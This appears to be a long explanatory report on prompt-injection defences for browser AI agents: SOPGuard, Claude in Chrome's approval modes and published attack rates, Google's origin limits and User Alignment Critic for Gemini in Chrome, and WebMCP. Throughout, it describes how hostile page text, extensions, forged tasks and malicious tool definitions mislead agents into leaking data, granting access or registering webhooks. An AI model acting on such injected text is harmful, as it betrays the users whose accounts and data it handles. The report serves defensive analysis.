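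That is encouraging, but it is not a guarantee. SOPGuard uses ordinary program code to assign the first label on each page and to make the final comparison, but it relies on the model for the labels in between. Under the worst-case assumption that Zverev and colleagues make about the model, any label it assigns after reading untrusted text cannot be trusted.

SOPGuard also checks only the text that an agent writes. If a misled agent clicks a button that cancels an order on another site, it copies no data, so SOPGuard has nothing to compare.

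### People who approve too much

The 0.00 also depends on Wang and colleagues counting a transfer as authorised once the user has approved it. If a user clicked Approve without reading and the insurance number went to Reddit, that would not count as a violation. Their benchmark therefore measures how reliably SOPGuard prompts users for approval, and they report no test of how people respond to the prompts.

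Earlier research suggests that people will answer carelessly. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite three studies, from 2007, 2008 and 2010, of security indicators on websites, phishing warnings in browsers, and permission prompts in Windows. They conclude that people don't reliably notice or obey warnings, and that frequent prompts tire them and lead to less secure behavior. The studies are old and none involved an AI agent. Still, a person who has handed a task to an agent is probably paying less attention than one who is doing it, so the problem could easily be worse with agents.

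SOPGuard would also show permission pop-ups for many harmless transfers. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the agent to send a shipping address from a shop to a friend on Discord. The pop-up asks the user to approve a transfer they have already requested. Someone who has the agent copy passengers' details from an email into an airline's booking form might see a pop-up for each field. After a dozen of these, a pop-up for a harmful transfer would be hard to tell from the rest.

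The pop-up names the two origins, which gives the user something specific to judge. A message about the insurer and Reddit should surprise someone who only wanted to discuss dentists. The pop-up would help less if the user had asked for some data to move between two sites, because the names are the same whether the agent is copying only an address or also a card number. Showing the text being copied would help, but the user would have more to read.

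In the Washington tests, agents often blocked the researchers' simple attacks by asking the user first. But if agents ask too often, people stop reading the prompts. In a study published in May 2026, the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab argued that conventional permission systems don't suit AI agents. The lab studied what influences people's permission decisions and trained a model to predict them, so that software could handle some permissions without asking. Fewer prompts would reduce fatigue, but a wrong prediction could release data that the user would have protected.

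### Several authors under one label

On the shop page described earlier, the delivery terms and a customer's review would have the same origin label, and SOPGuard would treat both as the shop's data.

SOPGuard cannot stop a leak within one site. If a review misleads the agent into posting the user's home address in the shop's public questions section, SOPGuard allows the post because the address and the destination both belong to the shop. The Instagram leak that Trail of Bits found was also within one site.

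Large platforms make this worse because they host many people's pages under one origin. Google serves its users' documents and forms from the same host name, so a private document and a stranger's form have the same label. SOPGuard would let an agent copy text from one to the other without requiring approval, even though agents leaked more to Google Forms than to any other destination.

Origins can also be too narrow. The check treats www.example.com and example.com as different, as the same-origin policy does. If a company keeps its accounts on one host name and its help pages on another, the user would see a pop-up whenever the agent used an order number from their account in a support request. These pop-ups would add to the fatigue without protecting anyone.

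The check would almost never apply to an embedded agent such as Page Agent's in-page version, because everything the agent reads and writes is on the site that installed it and so has the same label. In the support worker's case, the customer's complaint, the refund button and every other customer's address would all have the label of the company's admin panel.

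## Claude for Chrome and the permissions of a browser extension

Wang and colleagues could add SOPGuard to BrowserOS because the browser is open source. Anthropic's browsing agent runs inside Google's Chrome, which Anthropic can't change. The agent is an extension, first called Claude for Chrome and now Claude in Chrome, so most of its safeguards are limited to what Chrome lets an extension do. Only paying subscribers can use it, but the Chrome Web Store's *Claude* page shows 12 million users.

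### What the extension can do once installed

A site's developers install an in-page script such as Page Agent, and the same-origin policy confines it to their site. Users add an extension to Chrome themselves and accept a set of permissions when they do. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists 15 permissions with a reason for each. Some are trivial, such as playing a notification sound. The table shows six that would be useful to an attacker if nothing else limited the agent.

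| Permission | Why the extension needs it | What a misled agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| scripting | To read text on pages | Read private data on sites where the user is logged in |
| debugger | To click, type and take screenshots | Act as the user on those sites |
| tabs | To open, close and switch tabs | Go to a site the user had not opened |
| downloads | To save files and open them | Bring a hostile file onto the computer |
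| nativeMessaging | To work with Anthropic's desktop programs | Pass a stranger's text to software outside the browser |
| alarms | To run tasks on a schedule | Act while nobody is watching |

The debugger permission, which Chrome offers for developer tools, is the most powerful. A page can detect that Page Agent's simulated clicks come from a script, but a click sent through the debugger looks to the page like a person's click. Browser rules that require a person's click, such as the pop-up rule Iqbal mentions, therefore do little to restrain Claude for Chrome.

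Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and everything visible in them becomes part of the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. A screenshot doesn't record which origin each part of the page came from, so an email and the advert next to it are two areas of one picture. This is consistent with the Washington study, in which Claude for Chrome could read iframes from other origins.

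Chrome has much less information about an extension than about Google's own agent. It records that the user accepted the extension's permissions, but not what task the user has given Claude or which sites the task requires. Anthropic's software has to enforce any restriction narrower than those permissions.

Hallway, for example, offers both kinds of agent. According to its *Site Access*, Hallway's embedded agents don't need a site-access setting because each is designed to work on a single site. Its browser plugin has the setting, and by default the plugin's agent can read and act on any tab without asking.

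### Approval by site

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In "Manually approve", Claude asks the user before it acts. In "Automatically approve", it works without asking about every step, and an automatic check reviews each action. "Skip all approvals", which Anthropic used to call "Act without asking", removes both the questions and the check.

With manual approval, the user can allow a single action, refuse it, or allow everything Claude does on that website from then on. Approval by site addresses the risk that a misled agent will visit a site the task doesn't require. If the user has approved only Reddit and a comment there misleads Claude into trying to open the user's email, the user will see a permission request first.

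Per-site approval assumes that the user can judge which sites deserve trust, and that a trustworthy owner makes the whole site safe. The second assumption is false for webmail and any other site where strangers can add content. Approvals also accumulate, so once a user has approved both Reddit and webmail, even weeks apart, Claude can move from one to the other without asking.

In the older side panel, which some users still have, Claude turns the user's request into a plan that names the websites it will visit, and the user approves the plan before work starts. Claude must ask again before using any other site. This order is good because Claude lists the sites before it reads their pages. The protection is incomplete, though, because Claude takes a screenshot of the active tab when the user opens the panel, and a stranger may have written some of that tab's content. The newer panel, which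 runs as a session of Anthropic's general work agent Cowork, has no such plan.

### Approval by action

Even on an approved site, Claude asks the user before it downloads a file, grants an authorisation or enters potentially sensitive information into a page. These requests guard against harmful actions on sites the agent has a legitimate reason to visit, such as the reply that gave away a login code in Brave's demonstrated attack on Comet.

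The three are not equally easy to detect. Ordinary program code can recognise a download, but deciding whether a paragraph contains something private takes judgement, so this safeguard probably depends on a model to detect it. If that model has just read a stranger's text, it is exposed to any attack the text contains.

Asking the user to approve each action also assumes that they read each request and can tell whose purpose it serves. Frequent prompts make people careless, and the purpose is harder to judge when the task itself involves entering personal details.

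### Letting Claude act without asking

Anthropic's automatic mode is meant to reduce the number of permission prompts, and it is the default in the newer side panel. A safety check screens every action for signs of prompt injection or data theft. If it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking about each step. The extra checking uses more of the subscriber's allowance.

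This mode addresses attacks that arrive while the user is doing something else, and it relies more on Anthropic's software and less on the user's attention. The check has access to the latest screenshot, which helps it judge an action in context but may also expose it to the text that misled the agent. Before release, Anthropic had outside security experts try to get dangerous actions past the check. It still advises users to supervise closely, or switch to manual approval, when money, important files or messages in their name are involved.

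Skipping approvals gives users no protection, and Anthropic recommends it only to those who completely trust every action, file and app involved in the task. Hardly anyone who sends an agent to the open web can meet that condition.

In every mode, Claude may not make purchases, create accounts, trade shares, permanently delete emails or files, or download files from untrusted sources. These prohibitions are useful because they don't depend on the user. For example, even a persuasive page can't lead an agent to buy the wrong thing if the agent can't make purchases.

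Anthropic's pages are inconsistent on the details, however. The permissions guide requires the user's approval before Claude enters potentially sensitive information in any mode, yet it also describes "Skip all approvals" as a mode that never pauses to ask. The safety page lists entering sensitive data as prohibited outright. According to the store listing, Claude asks before making a purchase, but the guide forbids purchases. A user who relies on one of these limits can't be sure which version the software follows.

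The guide also prohibits "completing instructions from emails or web content". Taken literally, that would stop Claude from acting on a colleague's email when the user asks it to. In practice, the rule restates the aim of the instruction hierarchy and, like the hierarchy, depends on the model's training.

### Blocked sites, administrators' lists and separate profiles

Claude can't open adult sites or known piracy sites, and it asks for permission before it opens a financial site. The block protects against hostile site owners, who are more likely to be found in some categories of site than in others. The permission request protects the user's logged-in session, because a misled agent could do serious harm on a bank's site even if the bank is honest. Blocking a category needs no judgement from the user, but it works only for sites that Anthropic has identified, and the company thinks it has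 probably missed some. It also doesn't protect against a hostile comment on a respectable site.

On Team and Enterprise plans, administrators can set an allowlist of sites that Claude may use and a blocklist of sites it may not. The lists address employee mistakes, such as approving an unfamiliar site while a customer database is open in another tab. They rely on administrators, rather than employees, to know which sites are safe. The extension is on by default for both plans, except in organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for health data. Anthropic recommends starting with a restrictive allowlist and expanding it later.

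A short allowlist of a company's own tools gives Claude roughly the same access as several embedded agents combined. It keeps Claude off fraudsters' pages, but customers can still write in the support system. If the allowlist also includes the staff directory, a customer's message that misleads Claude can get it to copy data from one system to the other.

Anthropic also recommends a separate browser profile that has no access to banking, health or government accounts. Chrome keeps each profile's cookies apart, so an agent in the separate profile has no bank session to misuse, regardless of what it has read or which mode it is in. This measure depends less on the model than any other on these pages, but it does depend on the user, who has to set up the profile and avoid logging in to the bank there, even to save time. A related feature lets the password manager 1Password fill in a login without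 showing Claude the password or the one-time code, but Claude can still act in the session once the login succeeds.

Some of the safety page's remaining advice is hard to reconcile with the product. The page warns against using Claude on unfamiliar sites, sites with content from unknown users, work accounts with sensitive company data, and sites containing other people's personal information. An email inbox usually fits at least two of those descriptions, yet the store listing advertises inbox organisation as a feature. The safety page also states that users remain responsible for everything Claude does in the browser, including messages it sends.

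### Anthropic's published attack success rates

Anthropic has published figures for attacks on its browsing agent since the first pilot. The tests changed along with the models, so the figures can't be read as a single downward trend.

In the August 2025 pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. When the agent worked autonomously without safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. Safeguards reduced this to 11.2%. Willison called the lower figure "still a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to see how releasing such an agent without complete protection could be a good idea.

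By November 2025 Anthropic was using an adaptive attacker, which adjusts its text based on earlier results. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. Each percentage is the share of attacks encountered by a model that succeeded, based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts.

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
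| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

These twelve figures come from the same test, so they can be compared. The old safeguards barely helped Opus 4.5. With the improved ones, even Sonnet 4 did far better than Opus 4.5 did without safeguards, so the software around the model accounted for most of the improvement. The 11.2% rate from August can't be compared with the 1.4% rate from November, because the August test used a set of prepared cases, while the November attacker could keep trying.

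Later results are close to zero, and rates that low are hard to measure precisely with small samples. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the test results, gives a browser-use rate of 0.68% without safeguards for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. That is one success in 148 trials. If the trials were independent, this result is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%.

On the safety page, Anthropic reports an attack success rate below 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8 with the current safeguards, in an internal test that combines techniques known to work. If a million such attacks reached users, up to 800 could succeed. Anthropic warns that new kinds of attack may fall outside its tests. The figure also covers only one model, while the extension runs on all of the company's public models.

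Claude Opus 5 followed in July 2026. No attacks succeeded in the 129 scenarios of its browser test, according to The Decoder, which cites the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of a new model. If the scenarios are treated as a random sample, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, so the result can't show that Opus 5 beats the 0.08% figure. In a separate, more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

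Newer measurements have followed the zero for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. The newest card, from November, also covers prompt injection in agents, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### A hundred attempts

An attack with a low success rate per attempt can still be likely to succeed eventually, because an attacker can easily send more emails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. If p is 0.08%, the chance of at least one success with 100 attempts is about 8%.

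Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder reports the results of Gray Swan's tests of Opus 4.5, which used strong attacks and different numbers of attempts. These results can be compared with the formula's predictions.

| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

(The measured 63% matches the result of the worked example only by coincidence.)

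The gap probably exists because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In an extreme case, every attack works in one scenario out of a hundred and none works in the other 99. The average success rate per attempt is then 1%, and an attacker who makes a hundred attempts in each scenario still succeeds in only 1% of them, because repeated attempts don't help in the other 99.

VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Opus 4.6 in a test of computer use through a graphical interface, rather than browser use. Without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached that level after about eight. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

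Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. An attacker who can see why an attempt failed can write a better one, as Wang and colleagues did when they refined their text for Reddit. A text that works on one user will probably work on many others with the same model and settings, so successes may come in clusters. Defences can also respond to repetition, as when Claude's automatic mode goes back to asking the user after a series of blocked actions, which should make later attempts in that session harder.

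To judge how safe the agent is against a persistent attacker, a user needs the attack success rate after many attempts, which the 0.08% figure on the safety page doesn't provide.

### Forged tasks and other extensions

Anthropic's tests cover text on pages. Outside researchers have also found weaknesses in the extension itself, including the one used in the LayerX attack on login credentials, which still worked after Anthropic's change.

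travis.media's *Claude for Chrome*, a blog post that relays reporting by The Hacker News, describes a flaw that let forged tasks reach the extension and that Anthropic had not patched by mid-July 2026. The store listing for version 1.0.84, released on 28 July, mentions no security fix.

As with Page Agent's server for outside agents, a forged task reaches the agent with the user's authority, so training the model to distrust web pages doesn't help much. Manual approval helps because the forged task still leads to an approval request on the user's screen, and a user who didn't start a task has good reason to refuse. The automatic mode shows fewer requests, and its check may allow an action that fits the forged task.

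The threat model also includes other extensions. Many people have installed a coupon finder or a grammar checker with permission to change the pages they visit. Such an extension could add text to a page before Claude reads it, without approval from the page owner or Anthropic. Approving the site doesn't prevent this, because the user is judging the site's owner, not the extension's developer.

Anthropic's safety page gives no advice about other extensions. The separate profile it suggests would help here too, because Chrome installs extensions per profile. A new profile can start with only Claude's extension.

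## Chrome with Gemini and limits on which sites an agent may use

Google makes both the Chrome browser and Gemini, the model behind Chrome's built-in agent, so it can enforce limits inside the browser that Anthropic's extension can't. At first, the agent could only answer questions about pages. On 28 January 2026, Google added auto browse, which carries out whole tasks on websites, for paying subscribers in the US (Android Authority, *Chrome's latest feature lets you put your web browsing on autopilot*, 2026). Parker (2025) had published the security design about seven weeks earlier in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*.

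Parker, who works on Chrome's security team, assumes that any page may be hostile. Harmful text may come from a fraudster's site, an advert in an iframe or a customer's review, so the design doesn't rely on the site's owner being honest. Google trains Gemini to resist known attacks and to prefer the user's instructions over a page's. Parker still calls the *planning model*, which reads pages and chooses the agent's next action, "inherently vulnerable" to indirect prompt injection. The other safeguards are meant to keep a misled agent from doing harm outside the sites its task requires.

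### Two lists of origins for one T-shirt

Suppose a user asks Gemini to find a T-shirt that a fashion magazine recommends and put it in the cart at a clothing shop. The user is also logged in to an email account and a bank. Without limits on which sites it may use, a misled agent could use those accounts too.

In Google's design, the planning model proposes origins, and a separate *gating function*, which receives no untrusted page content, selects those relevant to the task. The approved origins make up the task's *Agent Origin Sets*. The agent may only read *read-only origins*, but it may read, click and type on *read-writable origins*. Here the magazine would be read-only and the shop read-writable, while the bank and the email account would be in neither set.

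The magazine's page may contain an advert in an iframe from an advertising company. That company's origin isn't on a list, so Chrome leaves the advert out of what it sends to the model. The advert's wording makes no difference, because the model never receives it. (An advert that a script writes straight into the page would still reach the model.)

A reader's comment under the article could still mislead the planning model into trying to open the user's email. The gating function would then check whether the email site is relevant to the request for a T-shirt, and should block access. If the comment misled the agent into posting the user's address under the article, Chrome would stop it from typing there because the agent has read-only access to the magazine's site.

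The lists interrupt the user less often than SOPGuard's pop-ups and leave the agent more freedom than the rule Trail of Bits proposed. But Chrome doesn't tie each piece of data to one permitted destination. If a user asks the agent to copy passengers' names from an email into an airline's booking form, both sites belong to the task, so the lists alone wouldn't stop the agent from copying something else from the inbox into the form.

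Private data can also reach the planning model from outside the task's sites. The model may use any page that the user has explicitly shared with Gemini in the same session, and it may receive content from tools. Google separates tool calls that read from those that write, and checks whether each call is appropriate for the task.

### The User Alignment Critic

The agent can click and type freely on the shop's own site, so it could order ten shirts or change the delivery address there. Before Chrome performs an action proposed by the planning model, Google's *User Alignment Critic*, a second model built with Gemini, checks whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action, which Parker calls metadata, but not the page.

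In the T-shirt task, the critic should approve adding a shirt to the cart and veto a change of address. After a veto, it sends feedback to the planning model, which tries another plan. If it fails repeatedly, the planning model can return control to the user. Parker says the design draws partly on the dual-LLM pattern, which separates the model that reads untrusted text from a more trusted one, and on CaMeL, a research project at Google DeepMind.

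This separation is valuable because text in a customer's review can't directly influence a model that doesn't read it, but the separation may not be complete. Parker says only that web content can't poison the critic "directly", and doesn't list what the metadata contains. If the metadata includes a button's label or the text the agent is about to type, an attacker may have written or influenced some of it. Under Zverev and colleagues' worst-case assumption, the attacker also chooses which action the planning model proposes, and can choose a harmful one that sounds like part of the task.

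The critic also has less information. Its input might include the agent's planned click on the shop's "Continue" button, but not the small print beside it saying that the click starts a monthly subscription. Parker accepts this loss of context because the critic only has to approve or reject actions, which is simpler than planning them.

### Addresses, confirmations and a classifier

An agent can leak data without typing on a page, because the web address it opens can contain private information. Chrome therefore lets the model write only known, public addresses. Before the agent opens a new origin, a variant of the critic judges whether the origin is relevant. The same check applies when a page tries to send the agent to another origin.

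Chrome asks the user for confirmation before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as those that handle banking or personal medical information. It also asks before Google Password Manager signs in to a site, and the model never has direct access to the saved passwords. Before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or ask the user to complete the step. In Parker's illustration of a T-shirt purchase, the agent stops and offers the user a button to take over the task.

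While the planning model runs, a classifier also checks every page the agent sees for indirect prompt injection. If it detects hostile text, Chrome blocks actions based on that text. Parker acknowledges that the classifier can't flag everything and gives no rates for misses or false alarms.

The table separates the safeguards that follow fixed rules from those that rely on a model's judgement.

| Safeguard | Type | What could get past it |
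|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent to the approved origins | Fixed rule | Harm on an approved origin |
| Decide which origins to approve | Model judgement | A fraudulent site that seems relevant |
| Restrict the addresses that the model writes | Fixed rule | Data that leaves another way, such as through a form |
| Veto actions that don't serve the task | Model judgement | A harmful action that sounds like part of the task |
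| Confirm visits to listed banking and medical sites | Fixed rule | A sensitive site missing from the list |
| Confirm sign-ins with saved passwords | Fixed rule | Sites where the user is already logged in |
| Pause before purchases and messages | Partly model judgement | A purchase that the agent doesn't recognise as one |
| Detect hostile text on pages | Model judgement | Unfamiliar wording, or a false claim with no instruction |

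Parker doesn't say which type the password check is, but it is probably one of the fixed rules because the password manager, not the agent, holds the passwords.

Chrome can enforce the list of origins in ordinary code, but a model decides what goes on the list. If the task is to buy a T-shirt, the user's bank is easy to rule out. An unfamiliar clothing shop is harder to judge because it is relevant to the task even if a fraudster owns it, and the gating function can't check its pages for signs of fraud. The classifier and Chrome's existing scam detection handle that check.

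### Harm that stays on the task's sites

Google's suggested uses for the agent include tasks that require it to read strangers' text. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, describes a recruiter's agent that scans public profiles on professional networking sites and creates files for promising candidates in the employer's applicant tracking system. Candidates write their own profiles, and the agent needs write access to the employer's system. If a profile misleads the agent into recording qualifications the candidate doesn't have, it can do so without leaving the task's sites. The critic would be reviewing the creation of a candidate file, which the recruiter asked for.

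*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested the agent Browser Use against attacks in which the harmful step is on a site the agent may use. The agent could visit only the origins in each test scenario, and the attacker could write on a page that the task led it to read. In all 53 attack runs where the user had given the agent a read-only task, it approved access for an outside program. In all 20 attack runs where the user had asked it to set something up, it registered an unauthorised webhook, an address to which a service automatically sends data.

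That result is not an estimate for Chrome, since the agent had no critic and its instructions didn't mention security. But it shows that a list of permitted sites achieves little by itself when the harmful step is on a permitted site. Chrome's other safeguards would have had a good chance of stopping the 53 approvals. The approval page was on a different origin from the page the agent was reading, so a gating function might have kept that origin off the list, and a critic should detect that granting access isn't part of a reading task. The webhooks are harder to stop, because registering one can be a normal part of setting up a service.

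*The Agent Clicks Approve* also tests a defence outside the agent, in which the misled agent still sends its request but the server rejects it. Chrome can't provide this protection for every site, so sites depend on their own developers for it.

A fake review that steers the agent to a worse or more expensive shirt could also get past the critic, because the user did want a shirt added to the cart. The user's best chance of noticing the switch is at the payment step.

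### What Google has released

Parker said that the first version of the origin limits would track only the read-writable origins. Chrome needs the read-only list to withhold unrelated iframes, but that list would come later, if at all. Consistent with this, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Gemini read iframes from other origins.

It isn't clear whether Google has added the read-only list since then. Berschadski wrote in August 2026 that Chrome limits the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task", but didn't mention separate permissions for reading and acting. Chromium's record of each task includes a list of added writable origins, as one would expect from the simpler version.

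In a copy of the Chromium (2025) source code stored in June 2026, the agent's general control on moves between origins was on by default, as was the prompt before sensitive sites. The check that confirms a move to a new origin was off. Comments in the code describe a trial mode for this check, in which the browser queries a server about whether the new origin is acceptable but only logs the answer. Another default let the agent's tool requests add new origins implicitly, which could weaken the limits if a misled agent can make such a request.

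The code also has a setting that hides iframes from other sites in screenshots, but it applies to a screenshot method that was off by default. Google can change these settings for groups of users through field trials, so a particular user's protections may differ from the defaults.

By July 2026, Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* told users to review a plan and click "Start Task" before the agent begins. The April version did not include this step. Reviewing the plan lets users correct a misunderstanding before the agent visits any sites for the task. But Gemini still chooses the sites, and the help page warns that Gemini may share users' personal information with them. That information can come from connected apps such as Google Workspace, which includes Gmail.

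The help page also lists more steps involving the user than Parker did. The agent may ask the user to take over to finalise a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account. It aims to ask for confirmation before it submits a form, changes the user's data, schedules an event or sends a message. These promises are tentative, and Google warns that Gemini could mistakenly make a purchase without permission. By contrast, under Anthropic's permissions guide, Claude may not make purchases in any mode.

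Google tells users that they are responsible for what the agent does and that monitoring it is the most important protection against these risks. But subscribers to the more expensive plan can request up to 200 tasks a day, and nobody is likely to watch that many closely.

Chrome's auto-browse feature reached Android phones in the US in August, according to Android Central's *Gemini's auto-browse in Chrome is finally here for Android*. In October, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* that it had arrived in India on desktop and Android.

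### Tests by Google and outsiders

Google tests the agent with software that generates hostile websites in a sandbox. The tests focus on text that could reach many people, such as social media posts and adverts, and on lasting harm, such as payments or stolen credentials. Parker says that engineers use the attack success rate to judge each change to the defences, but doesn't give the rate. Anthropic publishes such rates for Claude. Google also offers up to $20,000 to outside researchers who demonstrate a serious breach of the agent's security boundaries.

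Outside researchers don't appear to have published a test of how often the critic or the gating function makes the wrong decision. Some have found weaknesses involving browser extensions, which Parker does not list as a source of attack. Unit 42 discovered a flaw in Gemini in Chrome that a malicious extension could exploit, and Google fixed it in early January 2026, before auto browse launched. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that malicious extensions could manipulate agents in several browsers, including Chrome, Edge and Comet, as well as Claude's extension.

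Like Claude's site-by-site approval, Chrome's limits on origins don't stop an extension from adding text to an approved page. The critic could still veto an action that doesn't fit the task.

### What administrators can set

Google made auto browse available to eligible Workspace customers in the US in April 2026. Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, a help page for administrators, names three policies that control the feature. One governs whether employees can use it, and the other two hold lists of allowed and blocked addresses. (In May the page still said that managed users didn't have auto browse, so it may have been out of date.)

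An administrator's list is fixed, whereas Chrome's list for each task depends on which sites a model classifies as relevant. A company could limit the recruiter's agent to one professional network and the applicant tracking system, but the agent would still read candidates' profiles.

Administrators can also reduce the danger from extensions. Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) describe settings that block extensions by their category in the Chrome Web Store or by a risk score from an outside company. Google planned to introduce these settings gradually from Chrome 148, after an early preview in Chrome 147.

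Chrome Enterprise Premium, a paid version for organisations, applies rules against data loss to agents as well as employees. Berschadski says it inspects the data an agent handles and can block unauthorised transfers of sensitive information to public language models. Chrome's history also marks background pages the agent opened, which can help an employee work out later what the agent did.

The browser applies the employee's access limits to the agent, so the agent can't open or export data that the employee isn't authorised to use. But a candidate whose profile misleads a recruiter's agent could still benefit from the recruiter's access, just as a customer who misleads the support worker's Page Agent could benefit from that worker's access.

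## Tools and rules that websites publish for visiting agents

Chrome can restrict an agent to a clothing shop's site, but the model still has to infer what each button does. Two proposals would have the shop's developers, who already know this, publish it for visiting agents. WebMCP, which Google and Microsoft are developing, lets a page offer an agent named functions to call. CELLMATE, a research system, uses published rules to block requests that the user's task doesn't need.

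### A booking tool on a web page

WebMCP lets an agent call a page's functions instead of looking for buttons. The page's code registers each function with the browser as a *tool*, giving its name, a plain-language description, the format of its inputs and the code to run. Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* demonstrates this with a page for booking consultations. The page's bookSlot tool is described as "Reserve a 30-minute consultation" and requires a date, a time, a name and an email address.

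Suppose a user asks to book Tuesday at 2pm. The agent gets the list of tools from the browser, picks bookSlot and fills in the four values. The browser then runs the page's own booking code and returns the result. Without the tool, the agent would have to interpret about 40 page elements. Developers can also add attributes to an ordinary HTML form so that the browser offers the form as a tool.

WebMCP takes its name from MCP, the protocol behind Page Agent's server for outside agents. *When to use WebMCP and MCP* (Klepper and Kulikowski, 2026) explains that an MCP server has its own credentials and is available at any time. WebMCP tools instead run inside the open page, use the visitor's session and disappear when the visitor leaves. According to notes by the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group, the idea for WebMCP goes back to Alex Nahas, an Amazon engineer who was struggling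 to get agents authorised on internal services and realised that employees were already logged in through their browsers.

### Status in Chrome and at the W3C

WebMCP is still experimental. Google opened an early preview in February 2026, and since Chrome 149, in June, developers have been able to enrol live sites in an *origin trial*, a time-limited programme for testing new browser features. Nabors (2026), in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, gave Chrome 156 as the trial's last version. But on 26 November, Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP API updates* still listed WebMCP as an origin trial and described a new function for Chrome 160, which suggests that Google has extended the trial.

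Microsoft offers a similar trial in Edge. OpenAI goes further by letting the browser in its ChatGPT desktop app call sites' tools, except in Enterprise and Edu workspaces, according to Search Engine Journal.

The WebMCP specification is a draft from the W3C's Web Machine Learning Community Group and is not a W3C standard or on the W3C's standards track. In June 2026 the group decided to ask the W3C's architecture, privacy and security reviewers for comments, and had begun to move the work to a formal working group, according to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026). In early December, Microsoft's documentation still placed WebMCP in the community group.

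Apple's Safari team opposes the proposal. It argues that if a page is hard for agents to use, developers should improve the page's HTML and accessibility labels, which would also help people (quoted in Grigsby, 2026, *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*).

The W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews new web features, was divided over the security of WebMCP. In discussions recorded in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), Matthew Atkinson warned that standardising WebMCP would introduce security and privacy holes with no known solution. Dominic Farolino of Google, one of the specification's editors, replied that agents already mix up data from different sites when they fill in ordinary forms, and that no web API can prevent this. Atkinson accepted the point but thought that adding WebMCP to the web before those problems were solved would make things worse.

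Farolino is right that most of the dangers exist without WebMCP. But tool definitions give page owners a new place to put text that the agent reads and a person looking at the page doesn't see.

### Trust in both directions

An agent has to trust a tool's description, but a tool described as a price check could place an order. hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes the Safari team's objection, which cites the specification's warning that there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior".

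With MCP, the user or an app decides which servers to connect, but with WebMCP, any site the user visits can register tools. In its notes on the February 2026 draft, the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group objects that the user gets no notice of this and no chance to refuse, unlike when a site asks to use the camera.

The same-origin policy still limits what a fraudster's tool can do by itself. Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) explains that tools have the same access as the page's other code, so the tool can't open the user's email. The fraudster needs the agent to pass the tool private data as an input or to do something on another site. Huang's *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (2025) assumes that agents could have such data, including a user's browsing history and payment details, and could draw on several sites at once.

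The site also takes a risk, because each call arrives in the user's session. As with Page Agent's clicks, the server can't distinguish a call the user wanted from one caused by a stranger's comment.

Developers can build limits into a tool, such as a maximum refund. However, as Microsoft points out, WebMCP doesn't stop an agent from using the site's other controls. If the refund tool rejects a large amount, a misled agent may still be able to press the ordinary refund button, so the server has to enforce the limit too.

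### Hostile definitions and contaminated outputs

In its June 2026 guidance for agent builders, Chrome for Developers describes two ways for hostile text to reach an agent through WebMCP. The first is a *malicious manifest*, in which the page owner puts instructions for the agent in a tool's name, description or parameters. The second is a *contaminated output*, in which a legitimate site's tool returns text that somebody else wrote, such as a user's comment.

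A malicious manifest can influence the agent before it calls any tool. Khushal Sagar, another of the specification's editors, said at the June meeting that the model in Gemini in Chrome receives all of the page's tools at every step of its planning. The agent can't just ignore instructions in a tool's description, because it relies on the description to know when and how to use the tool. Checking the definitions once at the start isn't enough, because a page can remove and re-register its tools while the agent is working.

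By default, browsers don't let an iframe from another origin register tools, so an advertiser's iframe on a shop's page can't add a tool to the shop's list. But if the shop loads the advertiser's script directly into its page, that script can add tools.

To contaminate a tool's output, an attacker needs only permission to post on an honest site. Google Chrome Labs presents tools as more secure than having the agent read the page. This is plausible for some tools, since an agent that books through bookSlot may never need to read the comments further down the page. But a tool that fetches reviews returns the same text from strangers that the page displays, and an agent that uses tools may still read the rest of the page.

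### What the hints promise

Site owners can attach hints to their tools. Chrome for Developers (2026), in its guidance for site owners, describes three of them.

| Hint | What the site declares | What the agent can do with it | How a dishonest site could misuse it |
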